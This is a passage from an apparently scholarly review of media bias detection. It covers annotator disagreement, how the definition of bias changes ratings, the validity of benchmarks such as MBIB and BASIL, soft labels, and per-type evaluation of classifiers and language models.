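The votes also give a rough human benchmark. In this set, the average annotator matches the majority label on 75 + 60 + 30 = 165 of the 200 sentences, or 82.5%. The actual mix of splits in BABE may differ, but any mix that produces an alpha of 0.40 with balanced votes puts this figure between 80% and 85%. Current systems score in the same range, so they match the majority about as often as a single annotator does, although the annotator has a slight advantage because their own vote counts toward the majority. Further gains could come partly from learning which way five particular students lean when they are unsure, which would be of little use to anyone else.

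BABE contains direct evidence of such doubtful cases. Eight annotators labelled the first 1,700 sentences and tied on 9% of them, about 154 sentences, which Spinde and colleagues marked as "no agreement". This category is empty in the full dataset because five annotators cannot tie on a yes-or-no question, but the majority label hides any disagreement among them. A model trained only on that label is given the same target for a 3–2 sentence as for a 5–0 one, so it is trained to assign both the same probability of bias.

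Other rules for combining the same votes can give different labels. Färber and colleagues published three versions of their labels: the majority vote, the average, and an "intensified" vote that averages only the non-neutral answers if there are at least two. One of their sentences said that only dialogue and democratic procedures, rather than armed force, could restore order in the country. On a scale from 0 (objective) to 3 (subjective), its majority score is 0, its average is 1.0 and its intensified score is 2.5, so the five votes must have been 0, 0, 0, 2 and 3.

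### The same articles under different definitions

Researchers use different definitions for the same type of bias, though annotators might disagree less if they all had a clear one. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in a pre-registered experiment, with hypotheses fixed in advance. They used 300 English-language articles from 39 outlets and four categories of bias: linguistic, gender, political and text-level context. They wrote 24 definitions, covering three distinct concepts from the research literature for each category, each in a short version with one example and a long version with three.

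The 354 participants, all US residents, each read six articles. For each of the four categories, they saw one randomly assigned definition and rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that the article contained that kind of bias, giving 354 × 6 × 4 = 8,496 ratings. Four language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B) rated every article under every definition, adding another 28,800 ratings. All these ratings were released as the Multi-Definition Bias Detection Dataset (MUDD).

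The concepts for linguistic bias differ widely even though they share a name. The first was biased word choice, the second was grammar that hides or highlights who acted, and the third was demeaning labels for people. In the bus-fare story, "Bus fares were raised by 20 cents" has no loaded word, but it would be biased under the second definition because it doesn't say that the council raised them. "The council rammed through another punishing fare hike" is biased under the first definition but not the third, because it contains no demeaning label.

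Participants rated the articles at 3.77 on average when given the word-choice definition, 3.40 when given the grammar definition, and 2.97 when given the one about labels. The largest shift in the paper's comparison table is 0.84 points, although the highest and lowest of these averages differ by only 0.80.

| Category | Three concepts | Largest shift, people | Largest shift, by model | Alpha, same definition |
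|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Word choice; grammatical agency; demeaning labels | 0.84 | 1.08–1.47 | 0.17 |
| Gender | Visibility; stereotypes; irrelevant personal details | 0.34 | 0.06–0.96 | 0.11 |
| Political | Evaluative slant; selective coverage; interpretive framing | 0.19 | 0.37–0.76 | 0.56 |
| Context | Omission; unequal treatment of sources; gratuitous emotional detail | 0.21 | 0.71–0.78 | 0.18 |

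The concept had a statistically significant effect in all four categories. Length had a significant effect only for linguistic bias, where the long definitions raised ratings from 3.24 to 3.50. Wessel and colleagues conclude that the content of a definition matters and further elaboration does not. That is broadly right, but the 0.26-point effect of length on linguistic bias is larger than the effect of the concept on political or context bias.

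The last column of the table comes from the 15% of article–definition combinations that two to four people rated. Participants agreed moderately about political bias and hardly at all about the other types. The confidence interval for gender bias includes zero. Linguistic bias had looked like the easiest type to recognise, yet its alpha was only 0.17. The participants were untrained and judged whole articles, which may contain only a few loaded words, whereas BABE's students judged one sentence at a time.

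Political bias had the best agreement and the smallest shift. Wessel and colleagues take this to suggest that people share a fairly stable idea of it. Participants may instead have relied on their own idea and paid little attention to the definition. They reopened the political definitions about 6.5% of the time, compared with 21% for the linguistic and context ones.

For linguistic, gender and political bias, the definition mattered most for articles in the middle of the scale. This is a problem for yes-or-no labels, because a small shift in rating can change the label of an article near the dividing line. Participants' confidence did not help identify reliable ratings, since confident people gave more extreme ratings but did not agree more with one another.

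The language models were more sensitive to definitions than people were in every category, except for Llama on gender bias, where it gave nearly every article the lowest rating. Wessel and colleagues suggest that people bring a general sense of "bias" to any definition, while models follow the wording. That could help a researcher who wants one narrow concept applied consistently. But a poorly chosen definition is easy to overlook, because the models' stated confidence barely changed when their ratings did. GPT-4o and Claude agreed well with each other (correlations of 0.73 to 0.82), but correlations between models and people were only 0.26 to 0.51. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that people would see the same bias.

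The experiment has several limits. Wessel and colleagues made the three concepts in each category as different as they could justify, so the concepts behind two real datasets may differ less. The definition also explained only 4.4% of the variation in ratings of linguistic bias, and people given the same definition still disagreed widely. The participants were untrained and read just six articles each, so trained annotators might follow a definition more closely. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and two of the other models are small, so current models remain largely untested. Finally, Wessel and colleagues did not train classifiers on the ratings. It is reasonable to infer from their results that a classifier's score would change with the definition, but they did not test this.

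Even so, the experiment gives a better reason to distrust comparisons between datasets than low agreement alone. Averaging more votes would remove random disagreement, but not a difference in how people define bias.

### Validity problems in other benchmarks

Media bias research shares this problem with many language model benchmarks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers also had some trouble agreeing, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52 on 46 papers that two of them coded separately.

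Bean and colleagues' recommendations support the 2021 proposal to split up bias detection. In 61.2% of the papers, the construct combined several abilities, and they advise benchmark developers to measure each ability separately. They accept that a combined score can be useful when no single measure is adequate. A media bias benchmark that followed this advice could still include an overall F1, as long as it also included the separate scores.

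The review looked at what developers reported, while Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested validity with data in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models, dropping eight benchmarks from the main analyses because of saturation or formatting problems. Benchmarks that measure the same concept should rank the models similarly (convergent validity), and more similarly than benchmarks that measure different concepts (discriminant validity).

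Many benchmarks did poorly on one or the other. Safety benchmarks of the same concept, such as social bias or refusal of harmful requests, often produced weakly related rankings. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks ranked the models so similarly that they hardly seemed to measure separate abilities. In a subset of benchmarks, sharing a scoring format (multiple choice, exact match or grading by another language model) predicted similar rankings better than sharing a concept did.

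BBQ is a test of social stereotyping. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just reason badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks. A media bias classifier's F1 could be misleading in the same way if it mostly reflected sensitivity to emotional language.

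Desai and colleagues note that a weak correlation may mean that two benchmarks with the same label measure different but legitimate parts of a broad concept. This is quite likely with media bias, since there is no reason to expect a classifier that detects loaded words to be good at detecting omissions. A strong correlation can also arise because some models are better at everything. A similar study of media bias would have to compare many more classifiers than the four Fahs and colleagues used, on datasets for wording, context, sentiment and opinion.

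### Stricter definitions or soft labels

Researchers mainly respond to disagreement among annotators in one of two ways. They either treat it as a fault and try to reduce it with a strict definition and training, or keep it as information. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these approaches prescriptive and descriptive labelling. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply one stated view, whatever they personally think, while in descriptive labelling they give their own view.

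They tested the difference on hate speech, with 200 Twitter posts and three groups of 20 people. The descriptive group answered whether they personally found each post hateful, and had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines and had a kappa of 0.78. A control group, which was given only a short definition, had a kappa of 0.15.

This is compatible with the media bias experiment, where longer definitions made little difference. Those definitions only explained the same idea at greater length and added clear examples. They did not cover difficult cases or give examples of what does not count. Detailed guidelines like those used for hate speech can settle such cases, and that is probably what makes people agree.

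The gains for media bias have been smaller so far. Even with BABE's trained annotators, alpha was only about half the figure for hate speech. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* reports higher agreement, at 0.65 to 0.68. Its three researchers used a structured guideline, held weekly consensus meetings and looked for bias towards or against named parties in one conflict, which is a narrower question than whether a sentence is biased.

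Prescriptive labels are useful because an editor can read the guidelines, decide whether they suit the newsroom and then expect a classifier to apply them. Disagreement also helps with quality control, because it points to a careless annotator or a gap in the rules. But somebody has to choose the one view that the labels encode, and that choice can exclude the views of a minority. High agreement does not make the choice right. If the guidelines counted every sentence with an exclamation mark as biased, alpha would be close to 1 even though the labels would be useless.

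Consensus has a similar drawback on a smaller scale. When the three researchers in Hinterreiter's study marked biased words in one statement about abortion, two of them chose "greatest legal triumph" and "curdling", while the third also marked "on abortion rights". After a discussion, they kept only the two phrases all three had marked. "Abortion rights" is itself a contested term in American politics, so the third annotator may have noticed something real that the final labels leave out.

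In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Barbara Plank (2022) argues for keeping such differences. She considers much of what researchers call noise to be plausible variation, which arises because the text is ambiguous, people hold different values, or more than one answer is correct. She asks researchers to publish every annotator's labels and to evaluate models against the spread of answers as well as the majority. A media bias classifier could then show that readers disagree about a sentence, which is often more accurate than a firm yes or no.

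One way to score such a classifier is to measure the Manhattan distance between its probabilities and the annotators' vote shares. For a sentence with a 3–2 vote for "biased", a model that gives "biased" a probability of 0.95 has a distance of |0.95 − 0.60| + |0.05 − 0.40| = 0.70, while a model that gives it 0.60 has a distance of 0. Both models would be correct if scored against the majority label.

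*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) used this measure in a competition on learning from disagreement. The tasks were detecting irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and logical relations between sentences. Fifteen teams predicted the distribution of the annotators' answers, the answers of individual annotators, or both. The three systems that best predicted distributions all predicted individual annotators' answers first and then combined them. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came second overall. It gave a language model examples of how a particular annotator had labelled other texts, had the model predict that annotator's next label, and combined the predictions into soft labels.

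The irony data is the closest to BABE in form, with yes-or-no labels and about five annotators per item. The best system's average distance was 0.422, which means its estimate of the share of annotators who saw irony was off by 21 percentage points on average. A baseline that always predicted the most frequent distribution had an average distance of 0.518, or 26 points. At predicting individuals, the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time and the baseline 31.6%. Results were much better on the two datasets where the same four people had labelled everything and explained their answers. On logical relations, the lowest error rate was 12.4%, against 34.5% for the baseline. BABE also has a small, fixed group of annotators, so a model might learn their habits fairly well. But everyone in the competition's test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well a model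 could predict a new reader.

Soft labels also need far more annotators per sentence than media bias datasets have. If 60% of all readers would call a sentence biased, the share in a random sample of five has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5) = 0.22. Estimating it to within 10 points with 95% confidence takes about 92 people. BABE's annotators earned €15 an hour and labelled about 40 sentences an hour. At this rate, 92 labels for each of 3,700 sentences would cost around €128,000. The result would only represent readers in general if the annotators did. MBIC recruited 784 people, but *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) reports that 44.3% of them leaned left and 26.7% right.

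It is also hard to separate real differences of opinion from slips, since both produce a 4–1 vote. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical model that divides variation in labels into four parts: how hard the item is, an annotator's general tendency, passing circumstances, and the fit between a particular annotator and a particular item. The model also helps researchers decide whether to treat a task as having one true answer or several. To estimate the effect of passing circumstances, researchers need the same person to judge a text more than once. Wessel and colleagues recommend hiding duplicates among the items so that annotators do this unknowingly.

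The choice between the two responses depends on whether media bias is a property of the text under some standard or a perception of its readers. Partisan readers tend to see coverage as biased against their own side (the hostile media effect). If 40% of readers call a sentence biased because it accurately reports an unwelcome fact, a soft label of 0.4 correctly records their opinions but describes the sentence poorly. Soft labels suit researchers who study how audiences react. A published definition is easier to defend for an editor's tool or for any claim that one outlet is more slanted than another.

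Scoring a classifier separately for each type of bias also requires prescriptive definitions, because people cannot label omission and loaded wording separately unless the rules distinguish them. The individual votes are still worth keeping. Plank mentions studies that calculate F1 separately for items with different levels of agreement. Researchers could do this now for the part of BABE with eight annotators, whose labels Spinde and colleagues have released. If a classifier's errors were mostly on sentences with a 5–3 vote, clarifying the definition of bias would matter more than improving the model. Errors on unanimous sentences would be due to the classifier itself.

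## Scores broken down by type of bias

One way to split up bias detection is to sort the test sentences by the kind of bias they contain and score a classifier separately on each kind. The largest attempt so far is the Media Bias Identification Benchmark (MBIB). *Introducing MBIB* (Wessel, Horych et al., 2023) describes it as the first evaluation scheme of the kind that the BABE paper called for in 2021. Such a scheme needs a list of bias types, and the scores can show that a classifier is weak on a particular type only if the list includes it.

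### Two lists of types

The 2023 Media Bias Taxonomy by Spinde and colleagues has four main categories: linguistic, text-level context, reporting-level context and cognitive bias. Each has sub-types. Linguistic bias includes epistemological bias, which subtly changes how credible a statement seems. For example, "the mayor pointed out that the buses lose money" presents the loss as a fact, while "said" would only report the mayor's claim. Reporting-level context bias includes proximity bias, the tendency to give more coverage to events geographically or culturally close. The taxonomy lists hate speech and gender, racial and religious bias separately as related concepts, because they can occur in any of the four categories.

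Spinde and colleagues built their taxonomy from research literature, while Menzner and Leidner built their 2026 list mainly from examples in a set of 26,464 sentences. Menzner and Leidner's tool, BiasScanner, had flagged most of these sentences in texts that users submitted. They read random samples and added a type whenever a biased sentence didn't fit an existing one, ending up with 38 types in six families. Each type must be able to bias a sentence on its own, although one sentence can contain several.

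Menzner and Leidner had first tried MBIB's nine types, which are based on the 2023 taxonomy. Besides the unclear boundaries described earlier, they found the categories uneven, since "linguistic bias" covers all word choice while racial and gender bias each have a separate category. They also found no category for discrimination based on religion or disability, or for personal attacks on an opponent.

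Their most serious objection is that a text cannot show cognitive bias, which MBIB defines as readers' choices of articles and sources. This objection is decisive for a benchmark that gives classifiers only text. *Intertwined Biases Across Social Media Spheres* (Liu, Li and Wang, 2024) leaves cognitive bias out of its dataset for much the same reason.

A practical drawback of the longer list is that many of its types are rare. In Menzner and Leidner's sample of 155 biased sentences, the least common types each appeared in 1% to 4%. A type found in 2% of biased sentences would occur only about 36 times among the roughly 1,800 biased sentences in BABE. Examples of broad categories are easier to find, but MBIB still lacks enough examples for some of its categories.

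### How MBIB was built

Wessel, Horych and their co-authors reviewed 322 publications on media bias and listed the 115 datasets used in them. They rejected 44 as inaccessible or unlabelled, 17 for poor quality, 15 for belonging to other tasks such as sentiment analysis, and 10 for being too small. Five more did not fit the common format and two were not in English, which left 22.

The benchmark's nine tasks are the taxonomy's four categories plus hate speech, fake news, racial bias, gender bias and political bias. Only eight have data, because five of the six candidate datasets for reporting-level bias were not public and the sixth had no labels. The benchmark therefore has no score for bias by overall reporting, one of the three examples in the 2021 proposal.

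To combine the datasets, the researchers reduced every label to one of two values. For political bias, "left" and "right" both became "biased". In Liar, a dataset of fact-checked political statements, even "barely true" became "true". Half of the 22 datasets contain social media posts, so a large part of this media bias benchmark is not news.

The researchers tested five language models, including BART and ConvBERT, with five-fold cross-validation and equal numbers of positive and negative examples in each task. They calculated F1 in two ways. The pooled score, which the paper calls "micro", uses all of a task's predictions together, so large datasets dominate. The dataset average, which the paper calls "macro", is the mean of the F1 scores for each source dataset. It differs from the macro F1 used for BABE.

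The table gives the best score any of the five models achieved. The shares in the last column are from before the researchers balanced the classes.

| Task | Pooled F1 | Dataset average | Largest dataset and its share of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.890 | 0.731 | Kaggle Jigsaw, online comments (98%) |
| Racial bias | 0.877 | 0.617 | RedditBias, Reddit comments (78%) |
| Gender bias | 0.833 | 0.821 | RtGender, online comments (46%) |
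| Text-level context bias | 0.770 | 0.753 | Contextual Abuse Dataset, Reddit posts (93%) |
| Linguistic bias | 0.713 | 0.766 | Wiki Neutrality Corpus, Wikipedia (84%) |
| Cognitive bias | 0.704 | 0.500 | BIGNEWS, news sentences (99%) |
| Political bias | 0.704 | 0.711 | BIGNEWS, news sentences (99%) |
| Fake news | 0.681 | 0.753 | Liar, political statements (53%) |

Wessel and colleagues conclude that hate speech, racial bias and gender bias are easier to detect than cognitive and political bias. The pooled scores fit this conclusion, but the dataset averages do only in part. In the averages, racial bias drops from second place to seventh, below political bias, and fake news rises from last place to third. Racial bias has only two datasets, so its average of 0.617 could mean, for example, 0.95 on one and 0.28 on the other. If a score depends this much on the choice of dataset, it is weak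 evidence that a type of bias is easy to detect.

The pooled scores for cognitive and political bias, the two "hard" types, are almost identical because the two tasks use almost the same data, with BIGNEWS supplying more than 99% of the texts for each. The BIGNEWS labels are noisy because they come from ratings of whole outlets. A plain report of a council vote, for example, counts as biased if a partisan outlet published it. MBIB's example of cognitive bias is a BIGNEWS sentence about Republicans' confidence that voters will turn against a Democratic plan, which has nothing to do with a reader's choice of articles.

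The name of the text-level context task is also misleading. Most of its texts are Reddit posts labelled for abuse, and Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that informational bias is not covered. A good score is therefore little evidence that a classifier would notice the aside about the mayor's holiday in the bus-fare story.

### What the overall score hides

MBIB has two overall scores, one averaging the pooled scores across the eight tasks and the other averaging the dataset averages. For the best results in the table, these are 0.77 and 0.71, respectively. Every task counts equally, so BIGNEWS determines about a quarter of the overall pooled score.

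BABE, by contrast, has little effect on either average. It makes up less than 1% of the texts for linguistic bias. In the other average, it is one of eight datasets in one of eight tasks, which gives it a weight of 1/64. If a model's F1 on BABE fell from 0.80 to 0.60, its overall score would fall by only 0.003.

The same dilution can hide an improvement. In *MAGPIE*, Horych, Wessel and colleagues (2024) found that pre-training on 59 bias-related tasks raised RoBERTa's F1 on BABE from 0.808 to 0.841, averaged over 30 training runs. On MBIB, their model outperformed the benchmark's five original models on five of the eight tasks, but its average of 0.769 was only marginally better.

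Horych and colleagues also tested whether learning one kind of task helps with another. They grouped the 59 tasks into nine families and trained each pair together. Only the sentiment and emotion families improved the others on average, and by less than 0.4%. The media bias family made the others about 2% worse. This could mean the types require different skills, which would be a good reason to score them separately. But datasets with conflicting labelling rules would produce the same result. Training on all 59 tasks also still gave the best score on BABE.

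### Results for language models

*ChatGPT v.s. Media Bias* (Wen and Younes, 2024), an early test of a general-purpose chatbot on MBIB, is now mainly of historical interest. It tested GPT-3.5 on six of the tasks without training it on them, and compared it with fine-tuned versions of BART, ConvBERT and GPT-2.

| Task | GPT-3.5, pooled | Best fine-tuned model, pooled | GPT-3.5, dataset average | Best fine-tuned model, dataset average |
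|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Gender bias | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Racial bias | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Text-level context bias | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Fake news | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Cognitive bias | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Wen and Younes conclude that GPT-3.5 matched the fine-tuned models on hate speech and text-level context bias. This overstates its performance on hate speech, where its pooled score was 19 points lower. It is also hard to tell whether its failures were due to the type of bias, because each task had a different prompt. The prompt for cognitive bias was about the author's tone, although the definition concerns readers and most of the benchmark's labels for this task come from outlets.

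The fine-tuned models' scores are more informative when compared with the original MBIB results. ConvBERT's dataset average for text-level context bias was 0.75 in the original and 0.40 in Wen and Younes's study. They attribute the low averages to one of the task's two datasets, which had only 100 test examples and on which every model did badly. For racial bias, the best dataset average rose from 0.62 to 0.87. Both studies covered the same types of bias but used different selections of texts.

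More recent models do better on at least some types of bias. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, GPT, with no training on the task, agreed with human labels for political bias more closely than fine-tuned RoBERTa did. *Read Between the Lines* (2025) tested several 2025 models on political bias in Bangla news. Claude Sonnet 4 had a weighted F1 of 0.72, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.69 and GPT-5 Mini 0.65.

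Those studies cover a single type of bias, while *Improved Models for Media Bias Detection and Subcategorization* (Menzner and Leidner, 2024) covers 27. The researchers gave models a definition and two example sentences for each type, then asked them to find biased sentences and name the type. BiasScanner does something similar for its users when it explains each sentence it highlights. On 133 biased sentences that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4 named the right type 45% of the time. Across GPT-4 and four fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, accuracy was 61% for word choice and 0% for ambiguous attribution, in which a writer credits a view to unnamed "experts".

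These figures are less impressive and less informative than they look. Word choice was the correct answer for 53 of the 133 sentences, and ambiguous attribution for only four. A program that always answered "word choice" would have scored 40%. The models' labels also differed widely. On the BABE and BASIL test sentences, GPT-4 assigned the word choice label 775 times and the political bias label 36 times, while a GPT-3.5 model trained on synthetic examples assigned word choice 188 times and political bias 708 times.

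*HierBias* has the newest scores for several types of bias on one dataset, although its model is a fine-tuned RoBERTa and not a general-purpose language model. The model sorts biased BABE sentences into four types, with an F1 of 0.67 for loaded language, 0.61 for informational bias, and 0.59 for both framing and source restriction. The three other models tested also did best on loaded language, by about 7 points. These scores are better evidence than a comparison across datasets, but the paper does not specify who assigned the types or how many sentences each type had. BABE itself has no type labels and covers only bias in wording.

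### Whether a lower score means a harder type

A classifier's score on one type of bias can be low because the type is rare in the test data, the texts come from an unfamiliar source, or the labels are unreliable, so a lower score doesn't prove that the type is harder to detect. Spinde and colleagues left most models' scores out of their taxonomy because results from different datasets and tasks are not comparable.

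The Bangla results show the effect of rarity. Claude Sonnet 4's F1 was 0.80 for articles critical of the government and 0.60 for articles that favoured it. Most of this gap came from precision, which was 0.90 for critical articles and 0.52 for favourable ones. Recall was almost the same, at 0.73 and 0.70, so the lower F1 does not mean that the model missed a much larger share of the favourable articles.

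Precision depends on how common a label is. The averages in the paper imply that about half of the articles were critical and fewer than a quarter favourable. If favourable articles had also made up half of the test set, and Claude had made errors at the same rates, its F1 for them would have been about 0.76. Most of the 20-point gap therefore comes from favourable articles being less common.

Rarity can also make a type look easy, depending on the metric. Liu and colleagues collected YouTube comments and labelled them for six types of bias. They used weighted F1, which rewards a detector for getting the larger class right. If a share p of comments is biased, a program that never flags anything has a weighted F1 of

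2(1 − p)² / (2 − p)

The table applies this formula to comments about politics. The detectors' scores come from 100 comments that two people labelled by hand. The shares are estimates because they come from the detectors' own labels for all 1,971 comments.

| Type | Share of comments flagged | Detector's weighted F1 | Weighted F1 if nothing is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial bias | 5% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
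| Gender bias | 5% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Hate speech | 24% | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Political bias | 29% | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Linguistic bias | 25% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Text-level context bias | 24% | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Hate speech is the only type of bias on which the detector is clearly better than a program that detects nothing. The detector scores highest on racial and gender bias, but that program would score about as well on them. Even this ranking is uncertain, because so few comments were labelled by hand, with perhaps five of them racially biased.

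The source of the test texts can affect a detector's score more than the type of bias does. Liu and colleagues took the best racial bias detector trained on MBIB and ran it on the YouTube comments. Its weighted F1 fell to 0.12, from 0.82 on MBIB's own texts. Very few of the comments were racially biased, so a score this low means that the detector flagged nearly all of them. Racial bias was easy to detect only when the test texts resembled the training texts.

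Label quality is probably the main problem with MBIB's result for political bias. In the 2026 experiment on definitions, people agreed more about political bias than about linguistic, gender or context bias. MBIB's result is therefore more likely due to outlet labels being wrong for many individual sentences than to political bias being unusually hard to recognise.

Scores for each type can also mislead when a sentence contains more than one type of bias. "The council rammed through the fare hike days after the mayor's holiday in Portugal" contains both a loaded verb and an irrelevant fact. Flagging it raises a classifier's score for informational bias even if the classifier responded only to "rammed". Suppose 40 of 100 sentences with informational bias also have loaded wording. Classifier A from the earlier example, which catches 95% of loaded sentences and 20% of those biased only by context,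 would catch 38 + 12 = 50 of them. Its recall for informational bias would be 50%, but only 20% on the sentences without loaded words.

So far, little evidence supports MBIB's ranking of types. Somewhat better evidence suggests that loaded wording is easier to identify than other bias in news. It ranked first in HierBias, and first among the most common types in Menzner and Leidner's test. But both tests relied heavily on BABE, so they are not independent.

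### One corpus labelled for every type

A simple model shows what a better design has to do. Suppose a classifier's score on type t in dataset d is

score(t, d) = m + aₜ + b_d + e

where m is the average score, aₜ is the effect of the type, b_d is the effect of the dataset and e is random error. If each type has its own dataset, researchers can estimate only the sum aₜ + b_d. Any difference between two types could be entirely due to their datasets. If every type appears in the same dataset, b_d is the same for all of them and cancels out when their scores are compared.

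MBIB already allows one comparison of this kind, because RedditBias supplies 3,000 comments for gender bias and 2,620 for racial bias, all from the same site and annotation project. Scoring these two groups of comments separately would be more informative than comparing the overall scores on the two tasks.

For news, the same trained annotators would need to label every sentence in a set of articles for every type of bias, with the whole article in view and the option to assign several types to a sentence. Researchers could then report recall for each type separately on sentences that contain only that type and on sentences that also contain others.

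If a classifier answers only "biased" or "neutral", researchers should report one false-alarm rate for the whole corpus, because a false alarm on a neutral sentence does not belong to any type of bias. This would also remove the effect of a type's rarity on precision. For systems that name a type, such as HierBias, researchers can report a separate precision for each type, provided that they also report how common each type is.

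Evaluations should also report agreement between annotators for each type of bias. If a classifier matches the majority label on 70% of omissions and a single annotator does so on 72%, the classifier has little room to improve against those labels. The same 70% would be a weakness if single annotators matched the majority 95% of the time.

Sample size limits how many types of bias such a corpus can cover. To measure a recall of 80% to within 5 percentage points either way, researchers need about 246 sentences of a type. Four broad types would require about 1,000 biased sentences, if researchers could find equal numbers of each. For a type that makes up 2% of biased sentences, they would need to collect about 12,300 biased sentences to find 246 examples.

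Liu and colleagues came closest to this design by labelling the same comments for six types of bias. They found that the types often occur together, with hate speech and text-level context bias especially closely linked. But people labelled only 100 comments for each of five topics. Models, including GPT-3.5 and detectors trained on MBIB, labelled the rest, so some of the overlap may come from how the models label comments.

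Even a fully hand-labelled corpus would leave out reporting-level bias, which annotators cannot mark sentence by sentence and which would need a separate test.

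## Framing, omission and other bias that depends on context

A sentence-level classifier has to give a sentence the same label wherever it appears, even if the right label depends on the rest of the article. Suppose ten news reports contain the sentence "Bus fares will rise by 20 cents in May", and four of them leave out the free travel for children that the council agreed in the same vote. If a careful judge would call the sentence biased in those four reports, a sentence-level classifier does best by labelling it neutral every time, which is wrong in four of the ten reports. A larger model wouldn't do better, because the sentence doesn't show whether the report mentions the free travel.

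### One council vote, four kinds of slant

The table shows how four outlets might slant their coverage of the fare vote, and how much text a judge would need to notice.

| Kind of slant | What the outlet publishes | Smallest unit that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded wording | "A stubborn council brushed aside furious passengers on Tuesday and slapped 20 cents on bus fares." | One sentence, often one phrase |
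| Slanted selection of facts | "The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to raise bus fares by 20 cents. Fares also rose in 2022. Five of the seven councillors in favour drive to work." | The sentence and the article around it |
| Omitted fact | "The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to raise bus fares by 20 cents. The new fares start in May." | Two reports of the same vote, or one report and the council's minutes |
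| Skewed choice of stories | A fair and complete report of the vote, eight follow-ups on fares, and nothing on the auditors who questioned the road budget | Several weeks of the outlet's stories, and a list of what else happened |

A reader might be suspicious of the sentence about councillors who drive to work, but the same sentence would be unremarkable in an article about how councillors travel. The report that omits free travel for children contains nothing suspicious.

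Menzner and Leidner discuss a real omission. The *FAZ*, a conservative German newspaper, reported a poll in which only half the respondents called the public broadcaster ARD politically balanced and 22% said it leaned left. The article omitted the 19% who considered it conservative. The German Press Council reprimanded the newspaper. The two published figures add up to about 72%, so an alert reader could have guessed that something was missing, but would have needed the poll itself to know what.

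### BASIL: lexical and informational bias in the same articles

*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) introduced the BASIL dataset to compare loaded wording with slanted selection. The team chose 100 events, ten from each year between 2010 and 2019, and took one article on each from Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. Two annotators read the three articles on an event together, without knowing which outlets they came from. They marked every passage that tended to change a reader's feelings about one of the main people or groups in the story, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels.

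The annotators often disagreed about whether a detail was relevant background or an attempt to sway the reader. To decide, they checked the other two articles. If another outlet had included the same detail, it was probably relevant. The labels for informational bias therefore depend partly on articles that a sentence-level classifier never receives.

The sentence counts below come from *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020), in which van den Berg and Markert removed seven empty sentences from the dataset. The F1 scores for BERT are from Fan and colleagues, and the scores for flagging every sentence follow from the counts.

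| | Lexical bias | Informational bias |
|---|---|---|
| Marked passages | 478 (28%) | 1,249 (72%) |
| Sentences that contain it, out of 7,977 | 448 (5.6%) | 1,221 (15.3%) |
| Position in the article | More often in the first quarter | Spread evenly |
| F1 for finding sentences, fine-tuned BERT | 0.315 | 0.433 |
| F1 for finding sentences if a program flags all of them | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| F1 for finding the exact words, fine-tuned BERT | 0.260 | 0.187 |

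Informational bias was far more common. Fan and colleagues suggest that journalists consciously avoid biased language but can still slant a story, deliberately or carelessly, through the facts they include.

BERT's sentence-level F1 was higher for informational bias than for lexical bias (loaded wording) mostly because informational bias was more common, so the scores don't show that it is easier to detect. BERT's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 39% of the sentences with lexical bias and 6% of the others. If lexical bias had been as common as informational bias and BERT had still flagged sentences at these rates, its F1 for lexical bias would have been about 0.46, slightly above its score for informational bias. BERT also scored higher on lexical bias when it had to find the exact words.

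Both scores are low, and a larger model did not clearly solve the problem. In 2024, Menzner and Leidner fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on BASIL and got an F1 of 0.640 on a test sample in which about 45% of sentences were biased. Flagging every sentence as biased would have scored 0.617.

### How much context helps

If informational bias depends on context, a model that sees more context should detect it better. Van den Berg and Markert tested this on BASIL. They kept all three articles on an event together, in either the training set or the test set. Fan and colleagues had split the data by sentence, so a model could train on one sentence of an article and be tested on the next. RoBERTa scored 0.499 on a split by sentence and 0.422 on the split by event.

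In the models with article or event context, RoBERTa first turned each sentence into a vector. A second network then processed an article's vectors in order and condensed them into a summary. The final classifier received the target sentence together with the summary of its own article, or of all three articles on the event.

| What the model received | Precision | Recall | F1 for informational bias |
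|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 0.431 | 0.413 | 0.422 |
| Neighbouring sentences (best version) | 0.423 | 0.369 | 0.387 |
| The whole article | 0.388 | 0.478 | 0.428 |
| All three articles on the event | 0.397 | 0.496 | 0.441 |

Including neighbouring sentences made the results worse, probably because grouping sentences into longer inputs left fewer training examples. Only the model that used all three articles was significantly better than RoBERTa on single sentences, and it gained just 1.9 points.

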